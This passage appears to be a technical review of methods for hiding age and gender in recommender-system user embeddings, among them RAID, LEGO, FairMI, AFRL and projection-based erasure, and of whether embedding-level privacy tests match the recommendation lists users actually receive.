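Chen and colleagues replaced the penalty on moving embeddings with one on changing the recommendations. The new penalty uses each user's top 20 items before the change. It is high if items in the list swap places or if items from outside it score too close to those inside. The old lists record each user's taste, so the method doesn't need the original training data. To compare the penalties, they perturbed the embeddings at random 300 times and measured how similar the recommendation lists stayed. A good penalty should be high when the lists change a lot, so it should have a strong negative correlation with this similarity. The correlation was −0.77 for the new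 penalty and −0.26 for the old one.

The table shows their results for hiding three age bands on MovieLens-1M. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 33.3%.

| Method | Balanced accuracy for age | NDCG at 10 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 5.74% | |
| Adversarial training | 37.1% | 5.27% | 1,266 s |
| Matching during training | 33.4% | 5.66% | 944 s |
| Matching after training, old penalty | 33.3% | 5.42% | 78 s |
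| Matching after training, new penalty | 33.3% | 5.61% | 73 s |

Matching with the new penalty hid age completely from this attacker and reduced NDCG by 2.3%. Adversarial training hid age less well and reduced NDCG by 8.2%, so most of that loss was avoidable. Eight other types of attacker had a balanced accuracy between 31.7% and 33.8% after the same matching. The short running times don't include the initial training of the recommender, but a service that already has a trained recommender can skip that step.

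These results need some caution because Chaochao Chen is an author of both matching papers as well as *RAID* and *LEGO*, and the teams wrote their own implementations of the adversarial methods in their comparisons. The 2023 method also hid gender much less well when researchers reran it, so its success may depend heavily on how carefully a service tunes it.

### Matching during training

RAID matches the groups while the recommender is still learning. It measures the difference between groups with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the cheapest way to move one group's embeddings onto another's. Training begins with the recommendation loss alone, because early embeddings contain little information worth matching. It then adds a second term:

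L = L_rec + η Σ W²(Pᵢ, P\*).

Pᵢ is the distribution of group i, P\* is a shared centre, W is the Wasserstein distance, and η plays the same role as λ.

Larger groups have more influence on the centre, so fewer users have to move far. Suppose two equally common types of older user have embeddings at 1 and 3 on a line, and two types of younger user have embeddings at 0 and 2. If a quarter of users are older, the centre's points are at 0.25 and 2.25, so each younger user moves by 0.25 and each older user by 0.75. The method also penalises a centre that is too compact, because such a centre would give users with different tastes nearly the same embedding.

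Feng and colleagues recalculate the centre only every few rounds, which gives the embeddings a steadier target than an adversary that changes at every step. The table compares the methods on MovieLens-1M, with the attacker's balanced accuracy first and NDCG at 10 second. "After training" is the 2023 method with the old penalty.

| Recommender and attribute | None | After training | Adversarial | RAID |
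|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep matrix factorisation, gender | 74.9%, 5.2% | 49.1%, 5.1% | 61.1%, 4.9% | 50.0%, 4.6% |
| Neural collaborative filtering, gender | 74.9%, 5.4% | 50.0%, 4.2% | 51.8%, 4.7% | 50.0%, 4.7% |
| LightGCN, gender | 70.2%, 5.0% | 50.2%, 4.1% | 59.8%, 4.3% | 50.0%, 4.4% |
| Deep matrix factorisation, age | 62.2%, 5.2% | 33.3%, 4.3% | 60.0%, 4.5% | 33.3%, 4.5% |
| Neural collaborative filtering, age | 62.4%, 5.4% | 50.0%, 4.9% | 45.2%, 4.8% | 38.3%, 5.2% |
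| LightGCN, age | 56.6%, 5.0% | 33.3%, 4.1% | 39.2%, 3.8% | 33.3%, 4.5% |

In every row, RAID hid the attribute about as well as the alternatives or better, and it usually kept the most recommendation quality. The exception was gender with deep matrix factorisation, where matching after training hid the attribute just as well and lost much less quality. The comparison didn't include the newer penalty by Chen and colleagues, so we don't know whether RAID improves on it.

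RAID was less successful on Last.fm. With LightGCN, the attacker still identified gender with 64.4% balanced accuracy and age with 47.6%, so the unchanged NDCG of 5.7% doesn't show that hiding these attributes preserves recommendation quality. With neural collaborative filtering, RAID reduced the attacker's accuracy on both attributes to chance and lowered NDCG by only 0.1 points.

In one test, a support vector machine predicted gender from RAID's embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 41%. Reversing its answers would give 59%. The below-chance score may be a side effect of matching all users together. If the men and women in the attacker's training set still differ slightly in one direction, those in the test set must differ in the opposite direction for the overall averages to be equal.

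### Hiding several attributes with LEGO

A company may have to hide different attributes at different times, for example when users or regulators ask. Five attributes have 31 possible combinations, and adversarial training would need a separate run for each. Yu and colleagues also argue that removing attributes one after another can bring back those removed earlier, and that several adversaries can push an embedding in conflicting directions.

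The results of Escobedo and colleagues show little sign of such a conflict for gender and age. Two adversaries hid gender about as well as one did. Chen and colleagues also hid both attributes on MovieLens-1M by adding one matching term for each. The attacker's combined score was 43.9%, against 40% for guessing, and NDCG fell by 3.1%. The stronger argument for LEGO is therefore that it can adapt to new requests without starting again.

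LEGO works on the finished user embeddings in two steps:

1. For each attribute, make a separate copy of the embeddings and change it to remove information about that attribute, while keeping it close to the original.
2. Combine the copies into one embedding, U\* = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + …, and train only the weights α to reduce the information about all the chosen attributes.

When a new request arrives, the company makes copies only for attributes it hasn't handled before, then finds new weights. The copies don't depend on one another, so the company can make them in parallel.

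To estimate how much information an embedding contains about an attribute, LEGO trains a network to predict the probability of each group from the embedding. It then takes the average log probability of each user's true group and subtracts the average log probability of groups drawn from other users. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and for each user the network gives one of them a probability of 80% and is right 80% of the time. The estimate is 0.60 bits, which is above the 0.28 bits that such predictions contain. If the network always answers 50%, the estimate is zero. But a network too weak to find a pattern would also give a low estimate, so LEGO doesn't fully avoid the problem of relying on one classifier.

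Combining the copies can bring back information that was removed from individual copies. Suppose one copy has lost only its information about age and another only its information about gender. An equal mix would keep the shared information about taste, but also half of the original difference between age groups and half of the difference between men and women. The method works only if the copies and weights leave these differences too weak for an attacker to use. LEGO's good result for gender on MovieLens-1M doesn't rule out leftover information about the other attributes. A company would have to test every attribute again each time it changes the weights.

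## Splitting the embedding and restoring preferences

Adversarial training and distribution matching are meant to make the whole embedding uninformative about age. Other methods split the embedding into one part for the attribute and another for interests, so that a service can delete the first and keep the second. Some also train an extra component to restore preferences that the removal damaged. All the splitting methods have to handle tastes correlated with age, which belong in both parts.

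### One number per attribute

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, introduced an early method of this kind, called FFVAE. It compresses each input, such as an image or a row of statistics, into a code with two parts. One part, b, has a single number for each sensitive attribute, and the other part, z, contains everything else. Training has four goals:

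1. Reconstruct the input from z and b together.
2. Predict each attribute from its own number in b.
3. Make z and the numbers in b independent of one another.
4. Keep the distribution of codes close to a simple standard one.

A service can hide gender by deleting the number for gender, or hide both gender and age by deleting both numbers, without training a new model. It needs to know people's attributes only during training.

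Creager and colleagues first tested FFVAE on images of white shapes, sampled so that shape was correlated with horizontal position. The task was to predict position without shape influencing the prediction. Deleting the number for shape almost eliminated the difference in predictions between shapes, with very little loss of accuracy. None of the other methods reduced the difference by more than about 0.05. The results were less consistent on real data (neighbourhood statistics and photographs of celebrities), where no method did well for every group. Creager and colleagues remark that earlier research offered little guidance on separating correlated attributes.

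### What happens when age and taste are correlated

FFVAE's third goal conflicts with keeping all of a taste in z if that taste is correlated with age. Suppose age and a taste for classic films each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, which is higher than we would expect for a real taste. An embedding records both exactly, and we want to split it into an age part and a taste part.

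| Taste part | Age part | Variance of the taste kept | Correlation of the taste part with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| taste − 0.5 × age | age − 0.5 × taste | 80% | 0.45 |
| taste − 0.8 × age | age | 36% | 0 |
| taste | age | 100% | 0.80 |

In the first two rows, the two parts are uncorrelated. But in the first row the taste part still reveals age, because the age part no longer measures age exactly. Making the parts independent hides age only if the age part contains all of the embedding's information about age. In that case, the taste part loses 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in taste, the same as when we remove the age direction.

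Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, studied a similar case with noisy data. Two traits had a correlation of 0.8, and a linear model had to predict each trait from its own part of the embedding. Without constraints, the predictions explained 91.9% of the variance. Forcing the parts to be independent reduced this to 69.8%, even though the model was trained with the true values of both traits.

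Funke and colleagues recommend a weaker constraint, in which the parts have to be independent only among examples with the same value of a trait. With this constraint, the model explained 90.9% of the variance and still did when the correlation fell to zero in the test data, whereas the unconstrained model dropped to 87.6%. The constraint is close to the conditional goal of TC-LEACE, which works on finished embeddings, and has the same drawback that the taste part still reveals as much about age as the taste itself does.

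Correlated factors are a further problem for methods that look for separate factors without labels. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves that a model which assumes independent factors must mix them to fit correlated data optimally. If tall people in the data nearly always have big feet, for example, storing height and foot size separately does little to improve the model's fit. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) therefore distinguishes separating factors from making them independent, and relaxes the independence requirement.

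### FairMI

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Representation Learning for Recommendation*, applied the idea of two parts to recommenders. Their method, FairMI, first trains a graph network to predict users' gender from their choices. This network gives every user and every item a gender embedding, s. FairMI then trains an interest embedding, z, and uses only z to make recommendations. Besides the usual recommendation loss, z has two objectives, in which R stands for the user's choices:

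- Minimise I(z; s), the information that the interest embedding contains about the gender embedding.
- Maximise I(z; R | s), the information that the interest embedding adds about the user's choices when we already know the gender embedding.

A list of random numbers would meet the first objective perfectly, so FairMI needs the second to keep interests in z.

The second objective is conditional because some tastes carry information about both choices and the attribute. Suppose that older users like classics more often and that s gives the age group exactly. An unconditional objective, I(z; R), would reward z for storing a user's whole taste for classics, including the part that the age group already predicts, which would work against the first objective. The conditional objective rewards z only for storing the part that the age group doesn't predict.

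This objective doesn't guarantee good recommendations, because an embedding can keep as much information as possible and still predict tastes badly, as in the example of pairing older with younger users. FairMI therefore also needs the recommendation loss, which requires z to predict choices without using s.

FairMI estimates the two quantities by comparing users:

- For the first objective, a network predicts s from z. Training changes z until the prediction fits the user's own gender embedding no better than it fits other users'.
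- For the second, z plus a tenth of s has to match the user's own history better than the histories of other users whose gender embeddings point in a similar direction. Gender is little help in telling one woman's history from another woman's, so z has to rely on other interests.

The table shows what each component contributes on MovieLens-1M with LightGCN as the recommender. The last column compares how often each film appears in men's and women's top tens, where 0 means no difference.

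| Version | NDCG at 10 | Difference between men's and women's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender | 20.3% | 0.294 |
| Adversarial training | 19.7% | 0.152 |
| FairMI without the second objective | 19.6% | 0.143 |
| FairMI without the first objective | 21.4% | 0.210 |
| FairMI with an unconditional second objective | 21.3% | 0.160 |
| FairMI | 21.3% | 0.134 |

With only the independence objective, NDCG was 3% lower than for the ordinary recommender. Adding the second objective raised it by 9%. The unconditional version raised it just as much, so conditioning didn't improve accuracy. Conditioning did make the lists for men and women more alike, which suggests that it kept some gender information from returning along with the interests.

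Hiding gender lowers FairMI's NDCG by about 0.5% compared with a version that keeps the second objective but drops the first. FairMI's NDCG is still higher than the ordinary recommender's, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding gender, because the second objective gives FairMI an extra training signal.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues measured only the recommendation lists, so we don't know how well a probe could predict gender from z. FairMI makes z independent of s rather than of gender itself, so z can still contain any evidence about gender that s misses. The network that produces s only has to predict gender, so it could also err the other way and store a person's whole taste for romance as a clue. FairMI would then remove all of that taste from z, including the part unrelated to gender. Ideally, s would contain only the overlap between taste and gender, and the recommendations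 would lose only that.

### AFRL

Zhu, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment*, tried to store each attribute without such extras. Their method, AFRL, works on finished user embeddings and lets each user choose which attributes to hide. It derives two kinds of embedding from the original one, U:

- **Attribute embeddings.** For each attribute A, an encoder produces an embedding Z that minimises −I(Z; A) + β I(Z; U). Z should therefore reveal as much as possible about the attribute and as little as possible about anything else in U. Zhu and colleagues call this information alignment.
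- **A collaborative embedding.** This should contain the tastes that are unrelated to any of the attributes. Training keeps it close to U while making it hard for a set of adversaries, one per attribute, to predict the attributes from it.

If a user wants to hide her gender, AFRL replaces the gender embedding with zeros. A small network combines the collaborative embedding with the remaining attribute embeddings and passes the result to the original recommender. One trained model can therefore handle every combination of attributes.

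The alignment is only approximate. AFRL uses the squared length of Z as a substitute for I(Z; U), but an embedding can shrink to a tenth of its length and still contain the same information.

The table shows results on MovieLens-1M with SASRec, a recommender that predicts a user's next film from the sequence of previous ones. Each cell gives the probe's AUC, followed by NDCG at 10. The AUC in the last column is the average over the three attributes. PFRec is a rival method that learns separate settings for each combination of attributes.

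| Method | Gender hidden | Age hidden | Gender, age and occupation hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76, 57.1% | 0.73, 57.1% | 0.69, 57.1% |
| FFVAE | 0.57, 41.9% | 0.65, 40.4% | 0.60, 36.1% |
| PFRec | 0.52, 47.8% | 0.52, 46.8% | 0.52, 41.9% |
| AFRL | 0.55, 55.7% | 0.53, 55.4% | 0.55, 54.9% |

PFRec hid the attributes slightly better than AFRL but lost much more recommendation quality. AFRL was less successful on advertising clicks from the shopping site Taobao, where the AUC for gender fell only from 0.71 to 0.59 with the same recommender.

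When AFRL hides all three attributes, it uses only the collaborative embedding, and NDCG is still 96% of the original. When it hides only gender, it can add back the age and occupation embeddings, which raises NDCG from 54.9% to 55.7%. The collaborative embedding therefore provides most of the quality. In separate ablations, Zhu and colleagues found that removing it reduced accuracy more than removing the attribute embeddings did. Removing the attribute embeddings hardly changed how well the probe could predict the hidden attributes.

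AFRL deliberately keeps the information that one attribute carries about another. If a user hides her age but not her occupation, and her occupation is "retired", the occupation embedding still shows roughly how old she is. Zhu and colleagues argue that earlier methods lose accuracy because they delete such information even when it belongs to an attribute the user is willing to reveal.

The adversaries remove age-related tastes from the collaborative embedding for all users, including those who hide nothing. A user who is willing to reveal her age gets an age embedding, which ideally contains only her age. The network can use it to predict what people her age usually like, but not whether she shares those tastes.

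### Erasing first and repairing afterwards

In *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, Cui, Wang and Ning (2026) first erase the attribute and then train an extra component to recover accuracy. Their recommender, a version of Llama with one billion parameters, reads a prompt listing the films a user has watched and summarises the prompt in an embedding, h.

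The erasure extends INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes its direction. To find nonlinear signals as well, it works in four steps:

1. Add a little random noise to h, then calculate 4,096 extra numbers from it, each based on the cosine of a random weighted sum. A linear probe on these numbers behaves approximately like a nonlinear probe on h.
2. Train linear probes on the original and extra numbers together, and collect their weights in a matrix W.
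3. Calculate the projection that removes all of the probes' directions at once, P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W.
4. Keep only the block of P that acts on the original numbers, and multiply h by this block.

The fourth step keeps the embedding at the size the rest of the language model requires, but it can undo the erasure. Suppose h is a single number, there is one extra number g, and the probe weights them equally. The full projection turns h into 0.5h − 0.5g. The block for h alone turns it into 0.5h, which contains the same information as h. This example also shows that the block need not be a projection, although Cui and colleagues state that it is.

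When a service hides several attributes, removing the directions for all of them can delete too much information about taste. Cui and colleagues therefore insert a mixture-of-experts adapter after each attention block of the language model. Each adapter has a small trainable network (an expert) for each attribute, and two gates that control how much the erasure and the repair change each prompt's representation.

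The first gate gives each attribute k a weight αₖ, and the weights add up to 1. The adapter then applies each attribute's projection, Pₖ, only in proportion to its weight:

h\* = h − Σ αₖ (h − Pₖh).

The second gate sets how much each expert adds to the output. Both the gates and the experts train on the recommendation loss alone.

### Does the repair bring the attribute back?

The design can leave gender information in the embedding. With three attributes and equal weights, the component of h along the gender direction may shrink by only a third, and an expert can enlarge it again. The recommendation loss rewards the experts for any information that helps predict choices, even if it also reveals gender. The main protection is a probe that checks for leakage after each round of training. If it finds too much, the method recalculates the projections. Cui and colleagues report that this never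 took more than three updates.

They also tested the finished model with a fresh neural network probe. The table gives their results for predicting the next film on MovieLens-1M, where the model had to pick the right film from a hundred. The leakage gap is the average distance between the probe's AUC and 0.5.

| Hidden attributes | Right film ranked first | Right film in the top ten | Leakage gap |
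|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 82.7% | 0.178 |
| Gender | 39.7% | 64.9% | 0.009 |
| Age | 38.2% | 65.1% | 0.006 |
| Occupation | 38.6% | 65.2% | 0.017 |
| All three | 56.1% | 81.7% | 0.002 |

By this test, the repair did not bring the attributes back. But hiding three attributes surprisingly reduced accuracy far less than hiding one did. Cui and colleagues credit the adapter, which they designed for handling several attributes. They didn't test the same projections with and without it, though, so the improvement could also come from the first gate weakening the erasure.

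The very low leakage is also hard to explain, given that the gate never applies any projection in full. The final probe was the same type as the one used during training to decide whether to recalculate the projections. Another type might detect more, as XGBoost did on adversarially trained embeddings from which a neural network probe could recover little. Until someone tries this, we can't tell whether the overlap between gender and taste is gone or remains in a form that this probe can't detect.

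### Rescaling similarities to typical users

*Modular Debiasing of Latent User Representations in Prototype-based Recommender Systems* by Melchiorre, Masoudian and colleagues (2024) provides clearer evidence that a recommendation loss can strengthen a sensitive attribute. They used ProtoMF, a recommender whose user dimensions are interpretable. Each dimension measures how similar the user is to a prototype, an artificial user with a characteristic taste. For example, one prototype is close to *Gone with the Wind* and *An Affair to Remember*, and another to *Aliens* and *The Terminator*.

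The method leaves the trained recommender unchanged and learns a list of weights for each user. These multiply the user's similarities to the prototypes, so a similarity is weakened by a weight below 1 and strengthened by one above 1. Training minimises the recommendation loss plus λ times a loss for hiding the attribute, which is either the maximum mean discrepancy between groups or the loss from a set of adversaries. Each attribute has its own weights, which the user can switch on or off.

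With a small λ on music data, the probe's balanced accuracy for four age bands rose from 58.1% to 63.9%. Melchiorre and colleagues suggest that the recommendation loss added information about age to the weights because the hiding loss was too weak to prevent it. The adapter by Cui and colleagues trains without a hiding loss, so it depends entirely on its projections and the leakage check.

Stronger settings worked much better. Each cell below gives balanced accuracy and then NDCG at 10.

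| Data and attribute | Guessing | Original | Matching distributions | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, gender | 50% | 78.9%, 6.25% | 54.2%, 6.18% | 54.2%, 6.20% |
| Films, age | 14% | 46.5%, 6.25% | 23.2%, 5.94% | 23.2%, 6.18% |
| Music, gender | 50% | 72.3%, 7.54% | 53.6%, 7.45% | 60.0%, 7.55% |
| Music, age | 25% | 58.1%, 7.54% | 29.9%, 6.26% | 39.0%, 7.55% |

For films, the adversaries reduced NDCG by about 1% for either attribute, although age could still be predicted more accurately than by guessing. For age in the music data, matching distributions reduced NDCG by 17%. The adversaries did not reduce NDCG in that case, but they left much more information about age in the embeddings.

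Because the dimensions are readable, we can see how the weights changed the tastes that overlap with gender. On average, they weakened women's similarity to the prototypes for romance, drama and comedy, and strengthened their similarity to those for action and science fiction. For men they did the opposite. Before weighting, the ranking of film prototypes by similarity to the average woman had a correlation of −0.40 with the ranking for the average man. Afterwards the correlation was between 0.7 and 0.8.

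So this method partly replaces one group's typical tastes with the other group's. One woman's top ten lost *Clueless* and *Ever After* and gained *Alien* and *Terminator 2*. Her new list better matched the films she went on to choose, but other women may have preferred the romances.

Although the dimensions are readable, suitable weights could still turn a user's embedding into any other, because every similarity is above zero and every user has a separate weight for each one. The embedding stays close to the original only because the weights start near 1 and the recommendation loss discourages harmful changes. The prototypes mainly help people understand what changed.

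### Sparse autoencoders

Most recommenders don't have readable dimensions, but a sparse autoencoder can search for readable features in their finished embeddings. A common version works as follows:

1. Multiply the embedding by learned weights to calculate a score for each of several thousand features.
2. Keep the k highest positive scores and set the rest to zero.
3. Reconstruct the embedding by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its score.

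A sparse autoencoder describes each embedding with only a few features, so training tends to produce features that each stand for one recognisable thing. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, trained sparse autoencoders on user embeddings from the film data set MovieLens 25M. They found features that responded specifically to films with tags such as "Quentin Tarantino" and "James Bond", although the autoencoders had learned only from people's choices.

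The reconstruction is imperfect, so using it in place of the original embeddings makes recommendations somewhat worse even before the service hides anything. For 1,024-dimensional embeddings from ELSA, a linear recommender, reconstructions with eight active features preserved 87% of NDCG at 20. With 32 active features the figure was 94%, and training the autoencoder to preserve the embeddings' directions rather than their exact values raised it to 97%. The remaining 3% loss is still slightly more than Chen and colleagues lost by hiding age on MovieLens-1M.

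The type of recommender also matters. Spišák and colleagues had much more trouble reconstructing embeddings from a variational autoencoder, and training to preserve directions made the recommendations from these embeddings much worse. Ganhör and colleagues and Escobedo and colleagues used this type of recommender in their adversarial experiments.

*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* tested the effect of changing the six features in its shopping recommender that respond to women's clothing and shoes. For 50 shoppers, the researchers multiplied these features by 0.5 or 1.5 and compared the top 50 recommendations.

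| Change to the six features | Women's products | Men's products | Overlap with the original list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 31% | 100% |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 52% | 32% | 97% |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 54% | 30% | 97% |

Weakening the six features made bras, lingerie and flat shoes less common in the lists, and jeans and athletic clothing more common. The shares moved in the expected direction but by only one percentage point, which could be because other features also carry information about the same products. The experiment didn't include a probe to predict the shoppers' gender, so it can't show whether weakening the features hid it.

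Sparse features could still help the film analyst avoid some of her loss. If one dimension of her embedding mixes a taste for westerns with a taste for classics, an autoencoder might separate the two and let her delete only the one that reveals age. But a feature for classics is both a preference and a clue to age. If she deletes it, the recommender can no longer use it to recommend classics to people who love them, young or old. If she keeps it, anyone who can read the embedding can use it to guess who is older.

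## Does hiding the attribute in the embedding change the recommendations?

Researchers have judged most removal methods by how well a probe can still predict age or gender from the embeddings. But a probe can easily detect information that the scoring step doesn't use when it ranks films. A service that wants older and younger users to get similar recommendations therefore has to compare the recommendations themselves.

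### How a probe can find what the scores ignore

In the first worked example, which used three-dimensional embeddings, film A scored 1.37 and film B scored 1.06. Suppose we add a fourth dimension whose value is 1 for older users, −1 for younger users and 0.5 for every film.

| User | Score of film A | Score of film B |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 1.87 | 1.56 |
| Younger | 0.87 | 0.56 |

A probe can now predict age perfectly, with an AUC of 1. But film A is ahead by 0.31 for both users, because the new dimension changes every film's score by the same amount. The users therefore get identical recommendations, which can't be used to infer their age.

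A list that depends only on the embedding can't reveal more about a user's age than the embedding does. But most services also leave out films the user has already seen, so even a rule that ignores age can produce unequal lists. Suppose a service recommends the same classic to everyone who hasn't seen it. If 60% of older users and 20% of younger users have seen it, the service recommends it to 40% of older users and 80% of younger ones.

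Researchers studying word embeddings had already met a similar problem. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that a common measure of bias in English and Spanish word embeddings usually did not correlate with the errors of systems that used them, such as hate speech detectors. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) revisited the comparison because the measures applied to the embeddings and to the systems may have targeted different biases.

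### Predicting a user's group from 40 recommendations

Vassøy and colleagues made this comparison for recommenders. Besides their simulated users, they used MovieLens-1M, where the smaller of their two age groups made up 23.6% of users. They tested each model only on users outside its training data.

They compared an ordinary variational autoencoder with three versions that hide the attribute:

- **VAERel** adds films to a user's history and removes others, so that classifiers find it harder to predict the attribute from the resulting embedding. A budget limits the number of changes.
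- **VAE2Adv** works the same way, but trains new classifiers after spending at most half of the budget. These can pick up weaker clues that stronger ones had masked.
- **VAEAfrl\*** adapts AFRL, which filters the embedding instead of the history.

To measure how much the recommendations reveal about a user's group, they predicted the group from the user's top 40 recommendations in two ways. The simpler test uses each film's demographic ratio, the share of its interactions that come from the smaller group. If 80 of the 200 people who liked a film are women, its ratio is 0.4. The test ranks users by the median ratio of their 40 recommended films.

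The other test trains a neural network on the lists. It first learns an embedding for each film from the other films that the same people liked, which makes the network less likely to memorise a few rare films.

On MovieLens, the AUC of the list tests approached 0.5 for both gender and age while a probe on the embeddings still had an AUC of about 0.6. Once the lists reach parity, hiding the attribute further can't make them more alike, so losing more accuracy brings no benefit if parity is the only goal.

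Hiding gender and age more thoroughly can make recommendations substantially less accurate. In *Providing Previously Unseen Users Fair Recommendations Using Variational Autoencoders*, Vassøy, Langseth and Kille (2023) added random variation to the embeddings of a model that already hid both attributes fairly well. The probe's AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.60 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.56 for age. NDCG also fell by about a tenth, from 28.6% to 25.6%. They did not report whether the recommendation lists became more alike.

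An embedding AUC of 0.6 is not a safe threshold for every service. In simulated data where the two groups' tastes differed much less than in MovieLens, no model got close to 0.5 on the demographic ratio test.

The list tests may also miss information about the group. In a separate trial, Vassøy and colleagues gave neural classifiers artificial lists from which a simple average would have predicted the group with an AUC of about 0.6. After they added a few dimensions of noise per item, the classifiers routinely did no better than chance on lists of ten or more items. Vassøy and colleagues therefore recommend trusting whichever test gets the higher AUC, and accept that an ideal classifier might find more. But their embedding probe was a logistic regression, so a nonlinear probe might find more in the embeddings too.

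### Equal embedding scores, unequal lists

The embedding AUC is also a poor way to choose between methods. On MovieLens, two methods with the same embedding AUC could differ in how well their lists revealed a user's group. In the simulated data with more similar tastes, VAERel's lists revealed about as much as VAEAfrl\*'s, although VAERel's embedding AUC was about 0.04 higher. On MovieLens it was the other way round, so a service can't assume that the better method on one data set will be better on the service's own data.

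The 2023 experiments measured a similar mismatch. VAEadv uses an ordinary adversary. VAEgan and VAEemp split the embedding in two, as FFVAE does, but differ in how they make the parts independent. Each pair of figures in the table lists gender first, then age. List similarity compares the films recommended most often to each group. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if they share no films.

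| Model (MovieLens-1M) | NDCG at 10 | AUC of the embedding probe | List similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.1% | 0.80, 0.86 | 0.56, 0.54 |
| VAEadv | 28.0% | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.82, 0.79 |
| VAEgan | 27.7% | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.84 |
| VAEemp | 28.6% | 0.65, 0.63 | 0.80, 0.77 |

All three methods made the lists much more similar than the ordinary model did. VAEemp hid the attributes best in the embeddings, but its lists were the least similar of the three. The differences between the three methods are only about as large as the reported uncertainty. However, on music data VAEgan's lists were again the most similar and VAEemp's the least, even though the embedding probe's AUC for gender was almost the same for all three (0.66 to 0.67).

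Measures of list similarity can also give a bad score to a system that treats both groups alike. Vassøy and colleagues included a baseline that recommends random films to everyone, and tests that try to predict a user's group detected almost no difference between the groups. But the baseline got the worst possible similarity score, because two random selections from thousands of films rarely have top films in common.

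### When hiding gender makes the lists differ more

In language models, the recommendation lists for users of different genders can even become less alike as the internal trace of gender shrinks. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models pairs of prompts that listed the same films, books or games and differed only in the user's stated gender, age or race. They measured how much this difference changed the model's internal representation and its top ten recommendations. The average correlation between the two changes was at most 0.22 for any combination of domain and attribute.

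In two models, they then removed the gender direction from the five layers most sensitive to it. Both measures in the table are 0 if changing the stated gender has no effect. A list difference of 1 means the two lists share no items.

| Model and data | Internal difference, before and after | List difference, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.007, 0.001 | 0.40, 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.003, 0.002 | 0.38, 0.59 |
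| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011, 0.0001 | 0.36, 0.76 |

The projection may have disrupted the models more generally. Goksu and colleagues found that rewording a request could change a language model's film list more than adding a gender did, so part of the increase may have little to do with gender. The prompts also stated the gender, whereas an ordinary recommender infers it from a user's choices. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that a smaller internal difference means more similar lists.

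### Why other studies report perfect scores

A classifier could still predict gender and age from the embeddings of the best model that Vassøy and colleagues tested on MovieLens, with an AUC of about 0.6. Other methods seem to do much better on the same data. Feng and colleagues' RAID reduced an attacker's balanced accuracy for gender to 50.0%, and Yu and colleagues' LEGO reduced it from 71.3% to 51.2% on LightGCN. Vassøy and colleagues offer two explanations for scores like these.

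Most studies test on users who were present when the recommender was trained. Suppose older users average 0.8 higher than younger users in one dimension of the embedding. A method that knows everyone's age can lower each older user's value by 0.8 and close the gap. But when a new user joins and the service computes her embedding from her choices, it doesn't know her age, so it can't tell whether to lower her value. The gap can therefore remain among new users after it has closed among existing ones.

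Feng and colleagues trained their attacker on 80% of the users and tested it on the other 20%, which is a fair test of the attacker. But RAID had learned an embedding for every user and used the attribute labels to align the groups. It protects the users whose labels it used, but may not protect people who have never disclosed their age, who have the strongest reason to want it hidden.

The other explanation is that the probe overfitted. If scores differ widely between runs, their average may be misleading. When Yu and colleagues applied adversarial training to LightGCN on the smaller MovieLens data set, the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender averaged 54.8% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 18.3 points. An average near 50% can come from runs at 35% and 65%, both of which indicate a leak.

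Vassøy and colleagues base these explanations on experience and did not rerun the other methods on new users. Their models also compute each embedding from the user's history, whereas most models in the other studies store one per user. The explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the difference they account for.

### Privacy still requires a test of the embeddings

Recommending the same films to two users is not enough to keep their ages private, because an attacker who has their embeddings can examine those instead of the film scores. In the example with the fourth dimension, both users get the same films, but anyone who obtains their embeddings can tell who is older.

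List parity in one system also doesn't guarantee parity in others that use the same embeddings. An advertising system whose adverts differ in the fourth dimension would show older and younger users different adverts.

Recommendation lists still need their own privacy test, and even a short list can reveal a sensitive attribute. In Hayder's experiments on Yahoo film data, gender could be predicted with 70% accuracy from five recommendations and 71% from ten. Shuffling the ten films lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, so most of the information came from which films were on the list rather than their order.

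### Do people prefer the changed recommendations?

Even if a method makes the lists more similar, users may like them less. Wang and colleagues found that college students preferred college-major recommendations that reflected gender differences. But the two recommenders they compared also differed in other ways, including how they handled popular items. *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations* (Krause, Göritz and Gratz, 2025) repeated the study with more comparable models and about 800 participants.

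They used a catalogue of 100 German adult education courses. Their training data came from 284 people, 210 of them women, who each made 40 choices among four random courses. Women chose a course on baking a vegan Black Forest cake 38% of the times they saw it, compared with 9% for men. A method that removes gender differences should move this course down women's lists and up men's.

Before the user study, Krause and colleagues compared three ways of reducing gender's effect on course recommendations. One removed the gender direction from the embeddings by mean projection, and another subtracted each gender's average embedding from its members. Their own method learned how much each gender liked every course beyond individual taste and left that amount out of the score, without changing the embeddings.

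| Method | Average gap in a course's rank between women and men | Purity | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 places | | 73% |
| Gender direction removed | 2.24 places | 0.35 | 72% |
| Gender averages subtracted | 1.82 places | 0.72 | 72% |
| Gender effect left out of the scores | 1.43 places | 0.91 | 73% |

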